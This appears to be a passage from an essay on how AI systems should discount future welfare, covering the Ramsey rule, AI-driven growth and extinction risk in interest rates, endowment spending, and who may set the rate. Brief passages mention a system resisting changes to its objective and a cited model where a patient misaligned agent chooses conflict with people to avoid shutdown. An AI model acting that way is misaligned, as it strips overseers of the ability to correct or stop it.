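Nobody seems to have published a test in which language models trade lives or welfare at one date against lives or welfare at another. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close. It had four models divide social budgets for Spain and Germany, and all of them departed from actual European spending in similar ways. The study attributes this to models reflecting public debate, which focuses more on housing and youth unemployment than on pensions. Models might give future generations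 too much or too little weight for the same reason, but the study did not measure this.

Researchers have also estimated how many lives in one country GPT-4o treats as equal to one life in another, by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The same method could be used to compare deaths at different dates, by asking a model to choose between preventing 100 deaths this year and preventing some other number a century from now, among people of the same age, health and income. The model's δ is zero if it switches to the later programme at just over 100 deaths, and 1 percent if it switches at about 272.

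The test would have to separate δ from doubts about the future, which the American survey of life-saving programmes did not do. The prompt should therefore specify that both programmes will certainly work and that nothing else will save these people. Researchers could then ask the model how likely each programme is to succeed, to check that its answers reflect these assumptions.

Measuring η requires separate questions about money. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning in language models, includes problems in which someone should spread spending over time even with a discount factor of 1, because extra spending is worth less in a year when they already spend a lot. A preference for helping people now could also reflect an expectation that later people will be richer. Suppose a model with a δ of zero chooses between giving $100 to someone today and a larger sum to someone in the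 future who is twice as rich. If it switches to the future person when the larger sum reaches $200, its η is 1, and if it switches at $400, its η is 2.

Researchers should also separate the effect of distance in time from that of social distance. If a model gives less weight to strangers in 2126, they should check whether it gives equally low weight to strangers in another country today. They should also test the model when it is advising a user, advising a government and giving its own judgment, since it might reasonably use different discount rates in these roles.

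Comparing the results with human views would be harder. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that researchers could ask living people how to balance the interests of different generations, but usually do not. Models may also have seen the published surveys during training, so a test would need new questions. Some should be about dates and others about generations, because the wording matters so much.

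A model's answers to hypothetical questions may also differ from what it does when carrying out a task. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models perform the tasks they chose instead of just ranking them. A similar test could ask a model to draw up a full health budget and then measure how much of it goes to benefits that arrive after 2100. The plans would need to take equal effort to write. Wang and colleagues found that models choose shorter tasks when the work is tedious, so a model might otherwise neglect later benefits only because planning for them takes more work.

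## How growth and risk from AI would change the rate

Economists base their recommended discount rates on a world in which consumption per person grows by 1 or 2 percent a year. AI could make growth much faster or cause a catastrophe that ends it. Either prospect would change both rates calculated from ethical premises and rates taken from markets, so an AI system given a fixed rate at the start could soon be using the wrong one.

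### The Ramsey rule at other growth rates

The survey medians for economists and philosophers give the same discount rate when growth is 1.7 percent. The table shows the rates that the Ramsey rule gives for each group's medians at other growth rates, and what $1 million in fifty years would be worth today.

| Yearly growth | Economists' rate (δ = 0.5%, η = 1) | Philosophers' rate (δ = 0.075%, η = 1.25) | Value today, economists | Value today, philosophers |
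|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.075% | $779,000 | $963,000 |
| 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | $333,000 | $333,000 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 12.6% | $5,200 | $1,900 |

After fifty years of 10 percent growth, people would consume about 148 times as much as they do today, and an extra dollar would do them very little good. If growth stopped now, people in fifty years would be no richer than people today, and the rate would equal δ. The moral views, δ and η, are the same in every row. A planner who settled them for good would still have to revise the rate whenever the growth forecast changed.

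The forecast is also very uncertain, and averaging the possible growth rates misleads in the same way as averaging discount rates. Suppose a planner with the economists' values thinks that stagnation and 10 percent growth are equally likely. The two present values in the table average about $392,000, which is equivalent to a discount rate of 1.9 percent. That is well below the 5.5 percent implied by expected growth of 5 percent, and even below the 2.2 percent that applies if ordinary growth is certain. An even chance of an AI boom cuts the benefit's value only by about half compared with certain stagnation, because people would still badly need the money if the boom never came. Once people learned which future they were in, the right rate would move to 0.5 percent under stagnation or 10.5 percent under the boom.

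### Extra goods and extra lives

Fast growth lowers the value of extra goods, but it is no reason to care less about a death, an illness or a year of pain. In every row of the table, welfare in fifty years has 78 percent of the weight of welfare today under the economists' δ and 96 percent under the philosophers' δ.

An analyst who converts lives into dollars can easily undervalue future lives by keeping the dollar value of a life fixed as people grow richer. Suppose a government values preventing a death today at $10 million. If that figure stays fixed, then at 10 percent growth and a discount rate of 10.5 percent, preventing a death in fifty years would appear to be worth about $52,000 today. But each dollar matters less to richer people, so it takes more dollars to match the same amount of welfare. The dollar value of preventing a death therefore rises at a yearly rate of ηg, which here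 takes it to about $1.5 billion after fifty years. Discounted at 10.5 percent, this is worth $7.8 million today, or 78 percent of the original figure. The rise in the dollar value offsets the ηg part of the discount rate, so only δ reduces the value of preventing a future death.

The same reasoning applies to anything that AI does not make plentiful. If factories run by AI produce a hundred times as many goods while the number of coral reefs stays the same, the dollar value of a reef should rise steeply. An AI system that discounted the reef at the rate for factory goods, without raising its price, would undervalue it.

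### Why a boom or a catastrophe should raise interest rates

Someone who prefers market rates might hope to avoid forecasting AI, because investors already forecast it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) explains how investors' forecasts should affect interest rates. It considers AI that raises world growth above 30 percent a year and AI that causes human extinction.

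People who expect to be more than ten times as rich within a decade have little reason to save and good reason to borrow against their future income, which pushes up the interest rate. With δ at 1 percent and η at 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate of 2 percent when growth is 1 percent, and 31 percent when growth is 30 percent. People who fear extinction also have little reason to save, because they may not be alive to spend the money. A lender who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction each year will want roughly five extra percentage points of interest.

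Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates. The evidence supports the direction of the effect, but ten-year growth forecasts are far below 30 percent, so any estimate of the effect's size in an AI boom is an extrapolation.

They also set out exceptions. Rates could fall if AI makes the future more uncertain, because people save more when they fear bad outcomes. Growth might not raise rates if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, or if new products keep extra money as useful as before, though extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases. The economics blog Marginal Revolution makes a related objection in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), that "economic growth" is not really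 one thing.

In the January 2023 post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. A planner who uses the market rate has to assume that markets are not making that mistake.

### How bond yields moved when new models came out

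In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied interest rates around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points between three weeks before a release and three weeks after it.

The July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases into 17 around which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI, and 13 around which they pushed it back. The falls in yields were concentrated around the first group, and yields did not rise around the second.

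Thirty dates are a small sample, and many other things move bond markets, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases with randomly chosen dates in the same years. For all 30 releases, the change in yields was statistically significant from three weeks before to three weeks after (p = 0.04), but not over six weeks on each side (p = 0.13). For the 17 good-news releases, it was significant over both periods. A second test, which makes no assumption about how companies time their releases, gave weaker results. Yields still fell around good-news releases when the researchers left out any one, two or three dates, and when they controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

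The direction is the puzzle, since news of faster AI progress should raise rates if investors expect it to bring a boom or extinction. In a standard model, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. Andrews and Farboodi consider these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they discuss several other explanations:

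- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income, so the bond buyers save more.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income and so push rates down.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

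Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of the first explanation. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent.

In such an economy, the usual order would reverse, and the prescriptive rate would be higher than a descriptive rate based on safe bonds. The economists' median values would give a prescriptive rate of 11.5 percent, while the bond-based rate would be close to zero. A payment of $1 million in fifty years would be worth about $3,200 today at the prescriptive rate and nearly the full $1 million at the bond-based rate. At a descriptive rate based on the return on shares, it would be worth less than $50.

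The prescriptive figure is high because it uses average consumption. A worker whose income AI has held flat does not become 11 percent richer each year, and the economists' values imply a discount rate of only 0.5 percent for an extra dollar to that worker. The low bond rate may therefore be a better guide for projects that help people whose incomes do not grow, and the high Ramsey rate for projects that help people who share in the growth.

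The bond manager PIMCO suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI could lower real interest rates over the medium term even if it raises long-run growth.

### Investors' guesses inside an AI objective

If an AI system discounted at the market rate, its objectives would change with investors' beliefs about AI. For example, if the long-run rate fell by 0.1 percentage points after a model release, the system would give a benefit fifty years away 5 percent more weight, even though the benefit itself had not changed. A company could therefore alter the objectives of existing systems by releasing a new model.

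The system also could not tell why the rate had moved. Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 version shows that "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (an end to scarcity) have identical effects on bond prices in a standard model, because extra money is useless after either. With the economists' values, an interest rate of 10.5 percent could mean 10 percent growth and no risk of extinction, or 1.7 percent growth and an 8.3 percent yearly risk, which would leave less than a 2 percent chance of surviving fifty years. People in the future would need little help in the first case because they would be rich, while in the second, reducing the risk is probably the most useful thing anyone could do.

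If two assets pay out on the same date, the chance of extinction before that date affects both prices equally and cancels out of their ratio. Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary bonds with inflation-protected ones and found that the ratio moved at long maturities. Changes in the chance of doom or bliss therefore cannot fully explain the falling yields. The comparison still cannot show how likely investors think extinction is.

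If investors came to expect a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction and the interest rate rose from 2.2 to 4.2 percent, the weight on a benefit fifty years away would fall from 33 to 12 percent. The system would do less for the distant future, including less to prevent the catastrophe that investors fear.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in avoiding it. In their model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. Someone who cares only about their own life discounts at roughly m + M. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can discount less, because births make up for individual deaths. If the population is constant, their rate is M. With m at 1 percent and M at 0.1 percent, the first person discounts at about 1.1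 percent and the second at 0.1 percent. Births cannot make up for extinction, so a rise in M raises both rates by the same amount.

In their model, the rate depends on how much risk people believe there is, not on the actual risk. They call such beliefs highly speculative because human extinction has never happened. If investors ignored a real danger, the market rate would not reflect it, and an AI system that relied on that rate would not account for the danger either.

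### Treating survival as something people can change

A planner can take the chance of survival out of the discount rate and forecast it separately for each policy. If a policy makes survival more likely, the planner can then count that as a benefit of the policy.

For example, suppose the risk of extinction is 2 percent a year for the next twenty years, while people learn to control a dangerous technology, and 0.1 percent a year after that. If welfare stays at one unit a year and the planner has no other reason to discount, the future is worth about 687 units. A safety programme that lowered the risk to 0.1 percent immediately would raise this to 1,000, a gain of 313 years of welfare at today's level. An analyst who built the original risk into the discount rate, and used that rate both with and without the programme, would find no gain, because the programme raises the chance that people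 survive but not their welfare in the years they do.

Growiec and Prettner say that their conclusion does not hold if people believe an intervention will lower the risk, since people could then approve it and revise their beliefs about extinction. This is a large exception, because the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk. The paradox is more convincing as an explanation of why societies that fear extinction neglect schools or forests than as a reason to neglect safety.

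A lasting risk of extinction still lowers the value of reducing the risk now. If each year is worth one unit and the risk stays at 2 percent a year forever, the future is worth 50 units, and cutting this year's risk by a tenth of a percentage point gains 0.05 units. If the risk falls to 0.1 percent from next year, the same cut gains a full unit, because the expected future is longer. At 2 percent a year, there is also a 45 percent chance that extinction will come before a thirty-year research programme ends, so a high risk is a good reason to prefer prevention that works quickly.

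A bond yield reflects the danger that investors expect, given the prevention they think will happen. The planner cannot use it to forecast how the danger would differ with and without a particular programme, which this method requires.

### The claim that AI makes the rate zero

Ayoki (2025), in *Artificially created scarcity*, argues that AI drives the social discount rate to zero, the opposite of what most of this work concludes. Ayoki assumes a planner who sets δ to zero, which leaves a rate of ηg. Ayoki then says that AI lowers the return on additional capital, which keeps growth bounded, and that with η above 1 the rate must converge to zero.

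This result requires consumption growth to fall to zero, not just to stay bounded. Growth of 3 percent a year forever is bounded, and with η at 1.25 it gives a rate of 3.75 percent. But Ayoki also expects output to keep growing as AI replaces workers. The claim that AI will drive the value of extra consumption towards zero also conflicts with this result, because the discount rate for goods should be high if later goods are worth much less than present ones.

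Ayoki argues for a zero δ partly on ethical grounds and partly on the claim that any positive δ would make the future removal of carbon dioxide worthless today. That claim is mistaken, because at a δ of 2 percent, an endless stream of one unit of welfare a year is worth 50 units today.

The discount rate for goods would be zero if δ were zero, the risk of extinction were negligible and consumption stopped growing. Ayoki suggests that AI could almost eliminate the risk of catastrophe, which would meet the second condition. But the planner in the model chooses to set δ to zero, and could do so without AI. That choice gives a rate of zero for effects that an analyst measures directly as welfare, such as pain or illness, however fast the economy grows.

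## Which rate belongs in an AI system's objective

Economists developed most of these arguments for governments that appraise public projects. To apply them to an AI system, a designer has to decide which part of the system each one concerns. A planning system has a model of the world, which predicts the results of possible actions, and an objective, which ranks those results.

Pure time preference, δ, belongs in an AI system's objective, because no fact about investments can settle how much later welfare matters. The market return, r, describes what an agent can do with resources, so it belongs in the system's model of the world. For example, $100 invested at 3 percent a year grows to about $2,000 in a century.

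Card and Smith (2020) make a similar division in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*. People who judge actions by their results can disagree about how good each outcome is, how likely it is, or how much weight the distant future should get. If two AI systems give different recommendations about a sea wall, their developers should find out which of these differs before adjusting anything. If a system's forecasts for 2126 are uncertain, it should have wide probability distributions in its model instead of a high δ in its objective.

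People's impatience can also be part of the model. Kaplow, Moyer and Weisbach (2011), in *The Social Evaluation of Intergenerational Policies*, distinguish the empirical question of how individuals discount from the ethical question of how an outside evaluator should. They found that climate models often confuse the two. An AI system that designs a pension scheme needs an estimate of people's impatience to predict how many will withdraw their money early, but this does not imply that the system should give less weight to their welfare in old age.

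### An AI system that manages an endowment

Suppose an AI system manages a charity's endowment of $100 million, which earns 3 percent a year after inflation. The system's objective is the total good the charity does over all future years, discounted at δ. Each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, so welfare is logarithmic in spending and η is 1.

As in the simple saving model, spending should grow at (r − δ)/η a year, which here is 3 percent minus δ. If the system spends a constant share of the fund each year, the fund and the spending both grow at 3 percent minus that share, so the best share is δ.

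| δ | Spending in the first year | Fund after 100 years | Yearly spending after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $1.8 billion | $1.8 million |
| 1% | $1 million | $739 million | $7.4 million |
| 3% | $3 million | $100 million | $3 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $14 million | $680,000 |

The investments are equally good in every row, but the fund grows about 18-fold at a δ of 0.1 percent and about 7-fold at 1 percent. It does not grow at 3 percent, and at 5 percent it shrinks to about 14 percent of its original size.

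A designer who copied the market return into δ would count it twice. The model already includes the 3 percent return as a reason to wait, because a dollar left in the fund for a century becomes $20. With δ also at 3 percent, the objective divides the value of good done a century from now by 20. The two effects cancel, so the system gains nothing by waiting. If the return rose to 6 percent and the designer raised δ to match, the fund would pay out $6 million a year instead of $3 million. It would still not grow, so annual spending would be no higher a century from now than today.

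Careful defenders of market rates avoid this mistake by subtracting ηg from the return before inferring δ. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and η is 1, a 3 percent return implies a δ of 1 percent, and the endowment grows sevenfold. So the distinction between model and objective rules out copying r into δ, but it does not refute the deference argument that people's behaviour should determine the weight in the objective.

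A δ equal to the return can also have an ethical basis. Campbell and Martin, in *Sustainability in a Risky World*, examine a rule that welfare should not be expected to decline over time. If the return is constant and safe, the rule permits any δ up to that return. When δ equals the return, each generation consumes the return and passes on the capital intact. Trustees who wanted to treat all generations of beneficiaries alike might therefore choose 3 percent, without taking it as a measure of anyone's impatience.

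The spending share equals δ only when η is 1. In general, the formula that Campbell and Martin use gives

share spent each year = δ/η + (1 − 1/η) × r

With η at 2 and δ at 0.1 percent, the system spends 1.55 percent of the fund instead of 0.1 percent, and the fund grows about fourfold in a century. With η at 1 and δ at zero, the system would spend nothing and never help anyone, because it would always do better by waiting another year. Koopmans had such cases in mind when he warned that too much weight on distant generations is "self-defeating".

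### Discount factors that serve another purpose

It is harder to keep δ separate in reinforcement learning. Koopmans derived an economic discount factor by assuming that people prefer earlier rewards to equal later ones and that only the delay between rewards matters, not the calendar date. Rawat contrasts this derivation with engineers' use of the per-step discount factor, γ. An engineer may choose γ without believing either assumption.

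*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that γ should ideally come from the task, but that agents built on neural networks usually train more stably with a lower γ, even when the intended objective has no discounting. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns 1 point for navigating to its destination. The agent has no reason to hurry if γ is 1, but with a lower γ, each wasted step reduces the point's discounted value. A designer who only wanted to prevent delay could instead subtract a small penalty for each step, leaving γ to express only a judgment about the future.

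*Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes removing the discount factor by requiring that the total reward an agent can ever receive is at most 1. This keeps totals finite, but whoever designs the rewards still has to give some years more weight than others, because equal positive rewards in every year of an endless future would eventually exceed the limit.

The developer of a system with long-term effects should choose γ to suit training, state the intended δ separately, and test whether the finished system's choices match that δ.

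### Four roles for an AI system

The right δ also depends on whose welfare a system affects. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and are agreed on by the people they affect, instead of simply matching human preferences. The table applies this idea to discounting.

| Role | Descriptive approach | Prescriptive approach |
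|---|---|---|
| Assistant for one user | Interest rates available to the user, and the user's own impatience | Much the same, with limits on harm to other people |
| Company's agent | What investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk | The same for the company's money, but a social discount rate for harm to outsiders |
| Adviser on public policy | A rate based on bond yields, such as the 2 percent used by the Environmental Protection Agency | δ near zero, which gives about 2 to 4 percent for goods if η is 1 to 2 and growth is 2 percent |
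| System with lasting control over large resources | δ inferred from people's behaviour, because the system's own choices affect market rates | δ near zero apart from the risk of extinction, with no fixed rate for goods |

If a user owes money on a credit card at 20 percent and has savings that earn 4 percent, an assistant serving only that user should normally suggest repaying the debt, whatever the user's δ. When the user is deciding whether to spend money this year or next, the descriptive and prescriptive approaches largely agree that the user's own patience should count, because the same person bears the cost and gets the benefit.

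However, copying the user's behaviour exactly can produce plans that the user later abandons. Suppose someone discounts along the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + 0.2t), where t is the delay in months. At month 0, this person prefers $115 in month 13 to $100 in month 12, but when month 12 arrives, they prefer the $100. GPT-4o's choices followed a curve of this kind in *Utility Engineering* (2025), so a model might make the same reversal without being told to imitate the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences vary with context, and suggest that an assistant should aim to do what a good assistant would do. Here that might mean telling the user about the conflict and asking which plan to follow.

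An AI agent acting for a company doesn't need its own δ. It can discount at the return investors could get elsewhere on an equally risky investment. One shareholder may want money now and another in twenty years, but both generally gain from the investment with the highest market value, because the first can sell shares and the second can reinvest dividends.

That reasoning does not cover people outside the company. Suppose a waste store will leak in 60 years and do $100 million of damage, and a better lining would prevent this for $5 million. At the company's 8 percent, the damage has a present value of about $820,000, so the agent would reject the lining. At a social discount rate of 2 percent, the present value is $30 million. A descriptivist might leave the problem to regulators, while a prescriptivist would probably also want the agent to discount the harm at the lower rate.

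An AI system can neglect the future even if it has no discount rate. Card and Smith observe that common tests of fairness in machine learning measure only a decision's immediate results, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. A bank's lending system can pass such a test by approving equal shares of older and younger applicants, regardless of whether the loans help people start businesses or leave them in debt for years.

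The two approaches diverge more for an AI system that advises on public policy, because a government has to weigh gains to some people against losses to others. Kelleher quotes the American officials who set the social cost of carbon under President Obama. They relied mainly on market rates, which they called the "most defensible and transparent" choice given the usual theory of cost-benefit analysis. A prescriptivist would start from δ and η, and would want the government to defend both in public.

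An AI adviser could apply either the descriptive or the prescriptive method, but it has no special authority to choose between them. *What is the general Welfare?* describes the discount rate in climate models as "a choice made by researchers" and notes that nobody can ask unborn people what they prefer. If many ministries used the same AI model without specifying a rate, the model's default rate could influence policy in all of them.

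An AI system could have lasting control over large resources, for example by running a national investment fund or planning a government's spending for decades. In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (2025) distinguishes AI that takes part in markets from AI that acts as a social planner, and points out that future generations cannot return a favour. They also cannot complain or switch to another provider, as a dissatisfied user can.

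*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) shows how easily a descriptive rate can enter an AI system's objective. Its formal test of whether an AI government serves society's interests discounts later welfare "to model the fact that humans prefer immediate reward". That fact concerns people's impatience for their own rewards, but over long periods the formula also discounts the welfare of people not yet born. At a δ of 3 percent, the welfare of people a century from now would have only 5 percent of full weight. The authors could keep impatience in the model, where it helps to predict behaviour, and argue separately for a weight on later welfare.

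### Why large-scale control is different

Stern's objection to fixed discount rates for climate policy also applies to an AI system that controls a large part of an economy. The system's decisions help determine how the economy grows, so using a fixed discount rate for goods can lead to very bad decisions.

For example, suppose consumption is $20,000 per person and will not grow, δ is zero and η is 2, so the discount rate for goods is zero. Suppose also that the system could halve one generation's consumption to double that of a later generation of the same size. At a zero discount rate, losing $10,000 per person to gain $20,000 looks like a good trade. But with η at 2, the first generation loses twice as much welfare as the later one gains, because an extra dollar adds less welfare the more a person already consumes. A system that can cause changes this large should compare total welfare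 along each path instead of applying a discount rate to sums of money.

An AI system could also change the market rate it was told to follow. Suppose a large fund run by such a system takes its δ from the yield on government bonds, and its purchases push the yield down from 3 to 2 percent. The weight it gives to welfare a century away rises from 5 to 14 percent of the weight it gives to welfare today. If the fund then saves more and buys more bonds, the yield may fall again. Selling bonds could raise δ in the same way. Part of the market rate would then reflect the system's earlier decisions, so the rate would no longer be independent evidence of what people want.

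A small but patient system could eventually gain this kind of influence. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, an essay on how quickly charities should spend, discusses how an organisation can gain a growing share of the world's resources. This happens if it keeps its values and spends less than r − g of its wealth each year. With returns (r) of 3 percent and growth (g) of 2 percent, the limit is 1 percent. A fund that spent 0.1 percent a year would increase its share of world wealth about 2.5-fold in a century and 90-fold in five centuries.

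That calculation assumes the fund survives, nobody confiscates its money, and its own growth does not reduce returns. The discussion cites an estimate that nations have a 0.5 percent chance of ceasing to exist each year. An institution with the same risk would have an 8 percent chance of lasting 500 years. Still, a developer who gives an agent a very low δ should check how much the agent could accumulate.

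Finally, a mistake may be hard to correct. A user can change an assistant's instructions today, and a new government can ask its adviser for different calculations. But if a society depends on a system that allocates much of its investment, or the system resists changes to its objective, the original δ could stay in use for generations.

### The dangers of a rate that is too high or too low

If δ is too high, a system neglects distant harm and may also take more risks in the near term. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that can run out of resources and finds that shortening an agent's horizon can make it seek risks that a person with a longer horizon would want it to avoid.

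Suppose one way of running a fishery yields 1 unit of benefit a year forever, and another yields 2 units a year but has a 10 percent yearly chance of destroying the fish stock for good. At a discount rate of δ, their values are 1/δ and 2/(δ + 0.10). If δ is 1 percent, the safe method is worth 100 units and the risky one about 18. If δ is 15 percent, they are worth about 6.7 and 8. Any δ above 10 percent favours the risky method, because it gives too little weight to the years after a collapse.

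If δ is too low, people alive today may lose a great deal. The endowment with a δ of 0.1 percent spends $100,000 in its first year, enough to save 20 lives at $5,000 each, compared with 200 at a δ of 1 percent. Its yearly spending takes about 117 years to overtake the constant $3 million spent by the endowment with a δ of 3 percent. If a system controlled all of a society's wealth, the same formula would again lead to excessive saving, and people could consume only about a thirtieth of their income.

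Card and Smith suggest that concern for the long term itself limits such sacrifices, because people who ruin themselves can do less good later than people who give a smaller amount they can sustain. This protects people if hardship makes them less productive, but it offers little protection if a system can invest their income in machines that keep producing without them. Hauser adds that heavy use of AI to help future generations could harm them through its energy use.

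Patience does not always make a system cautious. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a society offered much faster growth from AI in exchange for an immediate risk of extinction, and finds that a more patient population would accept a higher risk because it gives more weight to the later benefits of growth. The planner in the model is much more willing to accept the risk when η is 1 or lower, since extra consumption can then raise welfare without limit.

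With η at 1 and δ close to zero, a planner would accept almost an 80 percent chance of immediate extinction to raise growth permanently from 2 to 10 percent, because almost all the value comes from endless growth, which would be five times as fast. With η at 2, welfare has a ceiling that ordinary growth would eventually approach, so a very patient planner would accept almost no risk to get near it sooner. A developer therefore can't make a system safe by lowering δ without also considering η.

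A low δ is more dangerous if the rest of the objective is wrong. In the model from *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), a misaligned agent that is patient enough chooses conflict with people rather than accept the risk that they will shut it down.

The endowment allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of error. If k is the δ the system uses divided by the right δ, the mistake does as much harm as cutting the ideal plan's spending in every year by

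1 − e^(−(k − 1 − ln k))

Setting δ too low can be better or worse than setting it too high. If the right δ is 1 percent, using 0.1 percent is as bad as losing 75 percent of the ideal spending every year, and using 5 percent is as bad as losing 91 percent. But if the right δ is 3 percent, using 0.1 percent is as bad as losing 91 percent, and using 5 percent is as bad as losing only 14 percent.

They also differ in what people can correct. Suppose the charity decides after fifty years that δ should have been 1 percent all along, which would have left it with $272 million. A fund run at 5 percent would have only $37 million left, while one run at 0.1 percent would have $426 million and could start spending more. The fund can recover more easily from excessive patience. But the additional money comes too late for people who died during those fifty years because the charity was saving.

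### Alternatives to one fixed rate

An adviser can avoid choosing a rate by showing results under several, as the Environmental Protection Agency did for the social cost of carbon. *What is the general Welfare?* quotes Paul Samuelson, who thought economists could legitimately examine the consequences of value judgments they did not share. For the city drainage project, an AI adviser could say that the work is worth its cost at any discount rate below 2.3 percent and explain which views about δ, η and growth lead to such rates.

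The adviser still influences the decision through the range of rates it shows. A minister who sees results for 1, 3 and 7 percent may treat 3 percent as the moderate choice, while one who sees results for 0.5, 1 and 3 percent may treat 3 percent as extreme. Showing several results is also not enough for a system that has to act by itself, such as one that decides each day how much of a fund to spend.

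A system with that much independence could refer important choices to people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For example, a charity's trustees might agree on a spending rule for the AI system to follow. This seems the best arrangement when people have time to consider the question. But a system that makes thousands of decisions a day needs a default for the ones it doesn't refer. It can also consult only people alive now, who may not have the authority to decide for later generations.

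Designers could also make the system uncertain about δ. Suppose it gives equal probability to values of 0.1 percent and 3 percent and averages the discount factors. In the endowment example, the share it should spend in the first year is 1 divided by the total weight it gives to all future years. That total is 1,000 at a δ of 0.1 percent and about 33 at 3 percent, so the average is about 517 and the share is 0.19 percent. The system therefore behaves almost as if it were sure of the lower value, which shows that uncertainty about δ does not automatically produce a compromise. If the designer corrects for the different scales by making each view's weight proportional to its δ, as Millner and Heal do, the share becomes 1.55 percent.

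Uncertainty about δ may still make a system easier to correct. An uncertain system can treat people's considered judgments as evidence about δ, whereas a system that is certain has no reason to change δ when people object. The designer has to specify that these judgments count as evidence, because the system cannot learn the right δ just by observing the world.

A designer could also protect future people with rules that the system may not trade against other benefits. Card and Smith describe such rules as restrictions on the actions an agent can consider. For example, the sustainability rule would stop the endowment from spending more than 3 percent a year, even if its δ were 5 percent, and would not affect a system with a δ of 1 percent.

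Campbell and Martin extend the rule to risky investments. Nobody can guarantee that welfare will never fall with such investments, so the rule requires only that it is not expected to fall. If returns vary without sudden crashes, the highest sustainable spending share is halfway between the safe return and the average return on the fund. With a safe return of 1 percent and an average of 5 percent, the system could spend 3 percent of the fund each year. The fund would still grow by 2 percent a year on average, which compensates later generations for the greater risk they face. If the number of beneficiaries grew by 1 percent a year, the spending limit would fall to 2 percent.

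This version protects later people's overall standard of living, but it would let a system use up a forest if it left enough other wealth. Campbell and Martin say their framework does not cover exhaustible resources. A designer who wanted to preserve particular things, such as a species or a source of clean water, would have to add separate rules. These rules would need risk thresholds, because almost any large project has a small chance of causing permanent damage, and a ban on all such risks would prevent the system from acting.

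To protect present people as well, the charity could require the system to spend between 1 and 3 percent of the fund each year. δ would then affect spending only within that range, and after a century of 3 percent returns the fund would be between one and about seven times its original size. This would limit the damage from setting δ too high or too low. But if the return fell to 0.5 percent, the fund could not pay out 1 percent a year and keep its value, so the charity would have to decide in advance whether the minimum payout or the fund's value takes priority.

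## Who has the authority to choose the rate

A charity's trustees can set limits for the AI system that manages its endowment because the law makes them responsible for the fund. Nobody has such clear authority over the discount rate in a climate policy, or in an AI model that advises several governments, because most of the people the rate will affect are not yet born. Descriptivists often reply that nobody needs such authority, since an analyst who uses market rates only reports how society already discounts.

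### Three decisions behind any measurement

Seth Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, argues that analysts cannot avoid value judgments in this way. People discount differently, so an analyst has to make three decisions before there is anything to report:

- whose views count, which Baum calls standing
- how to find out what those people's views are, which he calls measurement
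- how to combine the results into one rate, which he calls aggregation

The usual descriptive approach gives standing only to people alive now, infers their views from their market behavior, and weights those views by money ("one dollar, one vote"). Suppose one person has savings of $900,000 and discounts at 2 percent, while nine others have $10,000 each and discount at 6 percent. Weighting their rates by savings gives an average of about 2.4 percent, while counting each person equally gives 5.6 percent. A benefit of $1 million in a century is worth about $94,000 today at the savings-weighted rate and $3,700 at the equally weighted rate.

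Prescriptivists make the same three decisions. Under what Baum calls the elitist interpretation, only the people who design the analysis have standing, and the rate reflects their stated ethical views. Under the populist interpretation, future people have standing too. The analyst assumes how strength of preference relates to consumption, then adds up everyone's preferences, weighted by strength. Baum concludes that the two approaches are equally descriptive and equally prescriptive, and that their names are "deeply misleading".

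Baum is right that descriptivists cannot avoid ethics, but "equally" seems too strong. Once an analyst has chosen ten-year government bonds, the remaining choices are fairly narrow. The Environmental Protection Agency's averages for its two main periods all lay within 1.25 percentage points of each other, whereas the economists surveyed in 2014 recommended rates from 0 to 10 percent. Descriptivists exercise most of their freedom earlier, when they choose bonds over shares or savers over voters.

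### The same decisions in AI design

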